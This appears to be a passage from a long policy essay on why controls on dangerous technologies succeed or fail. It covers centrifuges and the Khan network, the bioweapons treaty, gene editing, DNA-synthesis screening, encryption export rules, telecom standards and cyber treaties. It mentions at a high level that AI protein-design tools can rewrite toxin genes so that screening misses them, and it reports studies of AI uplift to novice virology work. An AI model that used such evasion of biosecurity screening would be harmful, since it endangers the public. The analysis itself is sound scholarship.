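In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might have to face a world with 15, 20 or 25 of them. At the end of the 1970s there were five declared nuclear powers. Israel probably had weapons but did not admit it, and India had tested a device without building an arsenal. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, not including South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

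Kennedy made the forecast while arguing for a test ban, and was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. We therefore can't infer from the forecast whether the later treaties and controls held the number down or it would have stayed low without them.

All nine nuclear-armed states are among the 15 with enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can make the material for a bomb. The other six are Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Lack of technology can't explain why Germany and Japan have no bomb. They had American protection and had accepted inspections, and building one would have done them serious political harm.

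For states without such plants, motive and capacity are harder to separate. South Korea was exploring a bomb in the 1970s and had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed France to call off the sale and warned South Korea that it risked losing American protection. South Korea gave up the plant in 1976. The case doesn't settle the argument over supply controls, because either the cancelled sale or the threat to the alliance could explain why South Korea didn't build a bomb.

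### Could most countries build centrifuges by themselves?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the technical barrier has largely gone. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) adds that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources.

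Centrifuge plants can be far smaller than the first enrichment plants. Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), notes that the wartime plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and in 2014 it might have cost $20 million.

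Kemp's argument is mostly about g in the formula above. The basic centrifuge has changed little since the 1960s, but ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere, so building a centrifuge no longer requires the best workshops in the world. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most such states were content to have the option, and valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed proliferation more than they valued a weapon.

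Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats those states face and making the weapons a source of shame instead of status. These goals are much harder to write into a licensing rule, and Kemp admits that states that want nuclear weapons for prestige are a difficult case.

In Kemp's account, one barrier remains, which is that a state must know how to run a research programme. Libya's own institutions seem to have held it back, and Iraq's possibly did too. Kemp accepts that denying technology to such states can make these problems worse.

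### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for bombs. From the 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Parts came from workshops and trading companies in several countries, many of which held no nuclear supplier's licence that a government could revoke.

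Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's theft of a centrifuge design from Urenco slowed proliferation, even though it looks like a clear failure of supply control. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to copy this one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two on average.

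Libya and Iran received the same flawed design and had even less of the skill needed to make it work. Some of the parts they bought were used or broken. Khan later said neither country had the necessary infrastructure, trained people or know-how. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but didn't test a centrifuge based on a newer design until 2009.

Buying from a network also made the buyers easier to watch, because they used the same parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had the ship stopped. Libya gave up its programme that December. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every member state to pass laws against helping terrorists and other private groups obtain such weapons, and to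 control exports of the relevant goods.

Montgomery calls the result a nonproliferation success, which seems generous. Pakistan got the bomb, and North Korea chose a better Pakistani design, was probably making the parts at home by 2009, and now has a uranium programme in addition to the plutonium programme that supplied its first test in 2006. Iran started slowly but eventually accumulated hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The finding that countries that bought ready-made technology often did worse than those that built their own is still valuable, because it suggests that a blueprint conveys much less than one would expect.

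In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons if weapons designers stopped practising and retired without training successors. A future programme would have to relearn a good deal, though it would not have to start from nothing.

Defenders of supply controls can answer Kemp more directly. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* maintains that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp can reply that buying abroad was a shortcut they did not need, since other countries with modest resources had built centrifuges without it. Both accounts could be true, but of different states. The countries that succeeded alone may have been better run than the ones that most worry other governments, and controls are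 most useful against a state that has the motive and the money but can't organise the technical work.

Home-built centrifuges can also sometimes be detected. Montgomery notes that heat from a building probably helped reveal a suspected North Korean plant at Kangson, although Kemp regards secret plants as extremely difficult to detect.

The number of nuclear-armed states has risen by only one since Pakistan's tests in 1998, although the ability to build nuclear weapons has spread much faster. Kemp is probably right that this is mostly because states lack the motive to build them. Supply controls still seem worth keeping, since they are fairly cheap, delay the least competent programmes by years, and force buyers to deal with people whom intelligence agencies may be watching.

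### A biological ban without inspectors

Biological weapons require no scarce material comparable to enriched uranium, because dangerous microbes exist in nature and reproduce. The equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines and food. According to Harris's 2016 survey of the field for the American Academy, the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. That many items are harder to police than a few kinds of nuclear plant.

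The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nevertheless bans more than the nuclear treaties do. It forbids all parties, including the great powers, to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already decided in 1969 to end its offensive biological weapons programme, partly because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones would be of much military use. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

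The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. High barriers to entry did not stop a superpower with that many scientists, and other states had no good way of proving what it was doing because the treaty had no means of verification.

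In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to fix this. Its planned measures included challenge investigations into specific allegations and random visits to check states' declarations, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explains how low barriers undermine inspections. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, so inspectors can visit each one regularly. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, which often moved or changed.

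If a hypothetical country has 5,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 100 of them at random each year, a secret programme at one site has a 2 per cent chance of being visited each year. That is well below the break-even chance of detection in the repeated game described earlier, which was one in nine. A visit would also lead to detection only if the inspectors recognised what they saw, and Mahley doubted that even the most intrusive inspections would reveal anything useful.

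This calculation understates how useful the protocol could have been, because challenge investigations would have let states send inspectors to places they already suspected. The United States also had its own interests to protect. Mahley said that visits could expose business secrets and the American biodefence programme, which was the most extensive that any participant had described. Six weeks later, The New York Times revealed that this programme included secret projects close to the limits of the convention. In one of them, officials had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice, though it made only harmless microbes.

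The United States was the only country at the talks to oppose the protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the previous administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have embraced the agreement. If Harris was right, the technology made the protocol weak but did not make its collapse inevitable.

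### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The parties did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, the agreed passages bind nobody until the whole text is settled, and on the first day of the session several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private.

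The draft would create one body to advise on science and technology and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. On verification, it would mainly arrange further talks. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls also remained deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse exports, so the dispute over supply control also arises within the treaty.

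The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the conference that created the working group, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The list of things to cover also keeps growing, and Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also deal with risks from AI and with threats to agriculture and materiel.

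Success in December would still leave the convention without inspectors. But CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. The ban has made these weapons disreputable, and Kemp would like to see much the same kind of restraint for nuclear weapons.

### From Asilomar to the first gene-edited babies

Biologists once restrained their own research without a treaty. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They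 ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

Barriers to entry made this much easier. Few laboratories had the enzymes and skill for such work, most of them depended on public money, and the people who ran them knew each other. A scientist who ignored the request would have risked their reputation and funding. It also helped that the pause lasted only seven months and that researchers could expect to resume most of their work afterwards. The participants concentrated on laboratory accidents and left biological warfare off the agenda, so Asilomar provides little evidence about whether scientists could have restrained a determined government.

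By 2018 many more people could alter genes, because CRISPR, which scientists adapted for gene editing in 2012, had made it cheap and fairly simple to cut DNA at a chosen place. An international summit in 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to create a gene-edited baby until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later.

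He had needed a small team, couples willing to take part and the help of fertility doctors. A Chinese court later found that his group had forged ethical approval documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and nobody announced another such birth over the next six years, so the norm survived, though damaged. But a moratorium fails as soon as one person ignores it, and cheap tools increase the number of people who could do so.

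The two cases also differ in that the 2015 statement was much vaguer than the 1974 request, and He Jiankui may have hoped to become famous for being first. Falling barriers probably allowed him to act on that ambition outside the main research institutions.

Biologists may have another opportunity to act early. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in Science warned against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so the bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least a decade. For now, the few laboratories capable of the early steps could agree among themselves, much as Berg's colleagues did.

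### Cheap DNA and the firms that sell it

The price of made-to-order genes fell about a hundredfold between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, from roughly $10 to around ten cents per base pair, or letter of the genetic code. These figures come from price series published by Robert Carlson, who has tracked the industry for more than two decades. The price halved about every two and a half years, the rate in the second example at the start of this section. Most biologists no longer make DNA themselves but send a sequence to a company, which posts them the molecules.

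This concentrates the material among suppliers, who can check what they sell. Screening software compares each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the sequence and the customer, asks about the purpose, and may refuse or report the order. Firms in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and the consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

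A buyer refused by one firm can still try the remaining 20 per cent, so coverage matters as much as the quality of the screening software. Quality is also uneven. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 delivered them. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in Science that AI protein-design programs could rewrite the genes for toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned genes most likely to work.

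Cheap DNA also weakens companies' incentive to screen orders. Suppose a customer orders 3,000 base pairs and a specialist's review costs $50. At $10 per base pair, the order costs $30,000 and the review adds less than 0.2 per cent. At ten cents, the order costs $300 and the review adds 17 per cent, so a firm that skips the review can undercut its competitors. This creates a Prisoner's Dilemma among companies, which is a good argument for making screening compulsory.

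Governments have slowly moved towards doing so. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from firms that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would make screening mandatory. Such national rules would leave gaps unless most countries with DNA suppliers adopted them.

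### Does tacit knowledge still protect us?

Cheap DNA removes only part of the barrier. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would still have to turn the DNA into a living agent, produce enough of it and spread it effectively. Harris thought those last steps were much harder than people generally believe.

A good deal of historical evidence supports this view. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet Union moved an existing anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed instructions and dozens of experienced staff, but still needed about five years to reproduce the results. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money, tried and failed to make biological weapons, and killed people with nerve gas instead. The FBI concluded that a scientist who had worked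 on anthrax for the US Army for many years sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

But these cases are old, and biologists have since turned many delicate procedures into commercial kits and services. In 2017 a Canadian laboratory announced that it had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Some experts took this as proof that the barrier had fallen. Others pointed out that the laboratory, unlike a newcomer, had decades of experience with such viruses.

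AI has intensified the dispute, because a model can answer questions that a beginner would once have asked an experienced colleague. Greg McKelvey and Roger Brent argued in a 2025 RAND Corporation paper that people overrate tacit knowledge, and that clear written guidance can replace much of what experts call experience. If they are right, a good enough model could lower the last barrier even though nobody has published the missing knowledge in a convenient form.

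The models are already impressive on written tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked about practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with access to AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners without it.

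Results in the laboratory have been much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little experience spent eight weeks attempting harmless versions of tasks involved in virus work. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the Internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and so few people finished the sequence that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

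The gap between the written tests and the laboratory results is what one would expect if the work depends partly on hands-on skill. It may also mean that beginners did not know what to ask or could not tell good advice from bad, and better models could help with both. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so its reassuring result can't be relied on for long.

The answer affects how much governments should rely on DNA suppliers to screen orders. While skill remains scarce, an order that gets past screening will usually go to someone who can't do much with it. If AI makes skill plentiful, DNA may be the only thing an attacker still has to get from someone else, and firms that don't screen will become much more dangerous.

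## What difference does the number of users make?

The more people can use a technology, the more likely it is that one of them, like He Jiankui, will break a rule that almost everyone else keeps. If each of n people independently breaks a rule with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent for 10 people and 63 per cent for 1,000. To keep the chance at 1 per cent, p would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for 1,000 people and about one in 100 million for a million people.

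People don't decide independently whether to break the rule. A war, or news that somebody got away with it, may tempt many of them at once. Breaches then come in clusters, so the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives, but when breaches do happen, more people commit them.

The number of users matters more when a single breach can do great harm. One person who released a contagious engineered virus could start a pandemic, so a rule against doing so can fail even if 999 people in 1,000 obey it. Most rules can still work when a few people break them. If only one driver in 1,000 broke the speed limit, the roads would be very safe, and about as safe with ten times as many drivers. When harm builds up from many small breaches, the share of people who comply matters more than whether everyone does.

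### Why encryption controls became harder to sustain

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the field belonged largely to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. Then the government published a cipher for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

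The NSA tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The NSA also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that the government then turned to controlling products because it could not control research. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography and was a prominent critic of the controls.

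American law treated most encryption products as munitions. An exporter usually had to name the final customer and wait weeks or months for a licence. These rules were tolerable while banks were the main civilian customers, and the government exempted products meant only for banking. But the growth of the Web in the 1990s gave shops, hospitals and ordinary shoppers much the same need for security as banks, and the government could hardly review each one.

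In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on quicker approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every value in about 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so the same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded it was probably a political compromise.

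The controls also weakened security within the United States. American computer companies made about half their sales abroad and didn't want to support two versions of each product. Netscape did offer two versions of its browser, selling a strong one in American shops and putting a weaker 40-bit one on the Internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans also chose the download because it was more convenient.

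Strong encryption was already spreading without the help of large companies. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), whose keys were much longer than the export rules allowed. It soon reached other countries over the Internet. A grand jury investigated Zimmermann, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop the publication.

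The government's alternative was the Clipper system of 1993, which offered stronger encryption but kept copies of the keys for official use. Few adopted it.

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy as a whole. Thirteen of the sixteen members of its committee had security clearances, and many had worked in government, so critics of the export controls expected the committee to defend the controls. It concluded instead that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and that the government should gradually relax the controls without ending them. It also opposed any domestic ban. Millions of people already used encryption that the government had no key to, and it can be hard even to prove that a file is encrypted, because compressed data may look similar.

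The government gave way slowly. It allowed freer export of 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after campaigners had broken a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost about $250,000. In 1999 five House committees approved a bill to relax the rules, and the Clinton administration announced it would make similar changes itself. From January 2000, companies could export most retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Sales to foreign governments remained more restricted.

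Users did little of the lobbying, and most had probably never heard of a 40-bit key. They mattered mainly as customers, because their demand gave large companies a reason to fight the controls. Other things changed at the same time. The Cold War had ended, and programmers around the world were writing software that no single company owned. A researcher had persuaded two courts that computer code was protected speech. The armed forces wanted cheap commercial products with good security. The growth in users was probably the most important of these changes, but we can't separate its effect cleanly from the rest.

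### Delay and failure

American officials wanted the controls to keep strong encryption away from hostile governments and terrorists, and to keep most of the world's ordinary communications easy to intercept. A single breach damaged one of these aims much more than the other.

They had little chance of achieving the first aim. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and a determined group could download a program or copy one from someone else. As the National Research Council pointed out, a single copy taken abroad could be duplicated without limit. People with the most to hide had little reason to respect American licences or copyright.

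The controls did more for the second aim. A few thousand people using PGP barely affected the flow of readable messages, and may have drawn attention to themselves. Most customers wanted encryption built into ordinary software. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and an official study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. One survey counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but the council looked at brochures and manuals for several foreign ones and found serious weaknesses. The council therefore judged that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption. The controls were not the only cause, because few Americans used encryption either.

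Diffie and Landau think that export controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. If so, the controls delayed the spread of the technology, as controls on centrifuges did. But the controls also harmed security long after the law changed, because engineers had designed Internet standards to allow weak "export-grade" encryption and many servers continued to accept it.

In 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* showed how an attacker could trick a browser and a website into using this weak encryption. After a week of preparation, the attacker could break a connection in about a minute, and the method worked against 7 per cent of the million most popular sites that offered secure connections. The next year, another team found that a third of all secure web servers were open to an attack that exploited an obsolete protocol with 40-bit export ciphers. In 2023, as Vermeer notes, researchers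 found weaknesses linked to the same practice in a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries. A government can repeal a rule quickly, but its effects remain until the operators of millions of machines each remove them.

### Rules that users want

Encryption controls required people to give up something useful. Communications standards are easier to agree on because they become more useful to each user as more people adopt them, the same network effect that helped Intelsat.

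In the early 1850s, telegrams often had to stop at European borders, where a clerk wrote out each message and handed it to a colleague on the other side to send again. On 17 May 1865, twenty states signed a convention in Paris that founded the International Telegraph Union. They adopted Morse code for international traffic, agreed on common rules for charges, and gave everyone the right to send international telegrams. The union later became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is now part of the UN and also deals with radio and satellites.

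Connecting twenty countries through two-country treaties would have taken 190 agreements, one for each pair. In general, n members make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the twenty had split into two incompatible groups of ten, only 90 pairs could have exchanged messages easily. A country that left the union by itself would have lost easy contact with 19 others, while each of them would have lost it with only one. Members therefore had a good reason to keep the rules even without inspectors. One defection also did little damage to the other members, unlike the release of a dangerous virus.

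Radio users also need common rules, because they can interfere with each other's signals. Countries agree through the International Telecommunication Union which frequencies to use for purposes such as aviation, broadcasting and mobile phones. They then license users at home and register frequencies whose use could affect other countries. Interference is usually noticeable, and engineers can often locate its source.

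The International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) rules work well against accidental interference but much less well when a country interferes deliberately. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations for much of the Cold War. In 2024, after European satellites suffered interference that appeared to come from Russian territory, an ITU board called on Russia to stop it, but the ITU can't punish a state that ignores its requests.

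Internet standards have even less formal authority behind them. Engineers publish proposals, known as Requests for Comments, and develop many of them through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join. Companies are free to ignore the standards, but a product that can't communicate with others is hard to sell. The US government paid for much of the early work, then deliberately left the development of standards to private organisations. After that it could not count on getting its way, and the IETF once refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful access to communications easier, arguing among other things that this would harm security and privacy.

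A large number of users also makes a bad standard hard to replace. The Internet's original address system allows about 4.3 billion addresses, far too few for today's devices. Engineers published a replacement in 1995, but thirty years later only about half of Google's users connected through it. Each network gained little by switching before the others did.

### Who chooses the standard?

States that want a common rule may disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose two states must choose between standards A and B. If both use A, the first gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 2. If both use B, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each gets nothing. Once both have adopted A, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement, even though the second state would have preferred B.

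Outcomes like A and B, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, form what economists call a Pareto frontier. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argues that most disputes over international communications are about which point on this frontier to choose. He thinks power does more to explain the rules for communications than states' efforts to escape outcomes that are bad for everyone, which scholars of international institutions had concentrated on. A powerful state can decide who takes part, act before the others, or change the payoffs by linking the dispute to another issue.

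A state can get this power from having many users at home. Suppose the second state's domestic market is so large that using B alone is worth 2.5 to it. That is more than the 2 it gets from A, so it will refuse to join. In the 1960s European governments tried and failed to agree on a single system for colour television. France promoted its own, which the Soviet Union adopted, while West Germany and Britain chose a German one. Most people watched programmes from their own country, so incompatible systems were less of a problem for governments than incompatible telegraphs would have been.

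Countries have had the same conflict over satellite positions, which are also scarce. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. If satellites on the same frequencies need to be two degrees apart, there is room for only 180 of them. The ITU has mostly dealt with requests in the order it received them, which favoured rich countries because they were ready first. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the orbit above them, and other states rejected the claim. Poorer countries won a partial concession in 1988, when a conference reserved at least one position for every country in certain frequency bands.

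Tonga found another way to benefit. In the late 1980s it applied for sixteen positions, far more than it could use itself. After Intelsat and others objected, it settled for six and rented some of them out. The parties to these disputes disagreed about who should own the right to transmit, though none of them wanted satellites to drown out each other's signals.

Krasner found that such bargaining produced common rules for radio frequencies, where a determined outsider could disrupt everyone else's signals. It did much less to produce rules for photographing the Earth from space, because countries with satellites did not need the cooperation of the countries they photographed. Having many users therefore makes common rules more attractive only if they depend on each other. This dependence also gives weaker states something to bargain with.

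### Why cyber rules cover conduct

Hacking has few of these advantages. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers needs a working Internet, but not the bank's consent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a 2006 study that arranged weapons by how well efforts to stop their spread were likely to work, with nuclear weapons at one end, cyber weapons at the other and biological weapons in between. Writing a simple cyber weapon takes only an ordinary computer, so a ban on possession would be hard to enforce. A ban would also take tools away from many defenders, because security staff test their own systems with many of the same programs that criminals use.

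Governments have therefore mostly made rules about what people do with computers. Three sets of rules matter most.

| Rules | What they ask of states | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Make hacking, illegal interception and computer fraud crimes, preserve electronic evidence and help foreign investigators | Binding on about 80 states |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Criminalise similar acts and share electronic evidence for a wider range of serious crimes | 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs |
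| UN norms of state behaviour (2015) | Avoid damaging other countries' critical infrastructure or attacking their computer emergency teams, and don't knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks | Voluntary |

The Budapest Convention covers possession of hacking tools with intent to commit a crime, but it exempts authorised testing and lets states opt out of much of this provision. Its main effect is to make countries' laws similar enough for their police to cooperate. A criminal can attack victims in many countries from one laptop, so each country benefits when the others can investigate. But neither cybercrime treaty stops a government from building cyber weapons for its own forces.

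*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) gives the count of ratifications for the UN convention and notes that the United States has not signed. Russia first proposed the convention and wanted it to cover offences such as extremism and subversion. The resulting treaty is mostly about hacking and fraud, and Russia plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026).

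States are already discussing a protocol to widen the convention and will consider it at a meeting in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia's draft includes extremism, offences involving historical content, and a general clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information made with AI. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union want evidence of a gap in existing law before adding new crimes. The convention isn't in force, so nobody yet knows how well it works. The dispute resembles the one over standards because most governments want help catching fraudsters but disagree about what else should count as a crime.

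The UN norms deal with governments' own behaviour. In 2025 states agreed to create a permanent UN forum to discuss them, and it began work in 2026. In 2016 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences observed that the United States and others accepted that international law applied to cyber attacks but were unwilling to give up the option of carrying them out. The Academy also suggested that the lack of direct deaths from such attacks had reduced pressure for controls.

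An international ban on hacking tools would be almost hopeless because so many people use them. The number of users explains much less about why the major powers have no treaty limiting their own cyber operations. Relatively few governments can carry out the most sophisticated attacks, so such a treaty might need only a modest number of parties. Those governments would still have to give up useful weapons and find a way to detect cheating.

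### Intermediaries

Governments put duties on the firms that users depend on, such as Internet providers, app stores, banks and companies that sell DNA. There are far fewer of these firms than users, and governments seldom try to watch every user. Export controls on encryption worked the same way, through software companies.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of attempting something forbidden. If firms stop 90 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. If a fifth of the attempts go through firms that don't check, the chance is 24 per cent. Offenders who know which firms those are will prefer them, so the real figure could be much higher.

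The checks also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If 100 of a million customers intend harm, and firms catch 90 of them but wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else, they will flag about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 100 for each would-be offender they catch. Somebody then has to investigate everyone they flag, which usually means collecting more information about them. That may be acceptable for orders of dangerous DNA, which are rare and could help to kill many people, but it is much harder to justify for private messages.

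Strict rules on liability can make firms overcautious. China's proposed protocol could hold advertising, payment and technical support companies responsible if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. A company that fears prosecution has good reason to monitor customers closely and drop anyone who looks suspicious, including journalists and small charities. The company suffers little of the harm when its suspicions are wrong.

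Intermediaries also let a government affect millions of people with one order. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, reportedly after a secret government demand for access. Such a demand is far easier to enforce than a law against private encryption. But thieves and foreign spies may also find any way in that a company creates for the police.

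Working through firms also encourages governments to prefer large ones. A big company can afford lawyers and checks that would bankrupt a small competitor, and officials can deal more easily with a few companies than with thousands. Users may have less choice as a result, and outsiders may find it harder to launch the kind of experiment that became the Internet.

Governments can't regulate users through an intermediary if users don't need one. People can copy encryption programs, and AI models that anyone can download, from each other without asking the companies that made them. Governments have found it easier to control the machines and cables that software depends on, as Vermeer notes of the American government's approach to the Internet.

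## How does dependence on physical infrastructure help control?

Machines and cables are easier to govern than software partly because inspectors can find them. Satellites can photograph a data centre or a uranium plant, and the owner can't move it quickly. Inspectors can also count the equipment inside and compare the total with last year's, which helps with verification. To withhold a technology, a government also needs the equipment to be indispensable and to come from only a few suppliers.

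Most equipment lacks at least one of the properties that would make it easy to control. Every hacker needs a computer, but billions of people own one. Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, but a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. They become easy to spot only when someone installs thousands of them in a building that uses as much electricity as a town.

People can copy software and knowledge without depriving the owner of them, and nobody can reliably get the copies back. Seizing a smuggled centrifuge keeps the buyer from using it, but a government that seizes a laptop containing stolen designs can't know how many copies remain. Vermeer observes that failures to protect nuclear secrets were irreversible, and that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have focused on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

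Equipment also wears out, unlike a file. Suppose two countries have the same number of AI chips and one of them can no longer buy any. If a tenth of its chips fail each year while its rival doubles its stock each year, it will have only 9 per cent as many as the rival after three years.

### Regulating an open network

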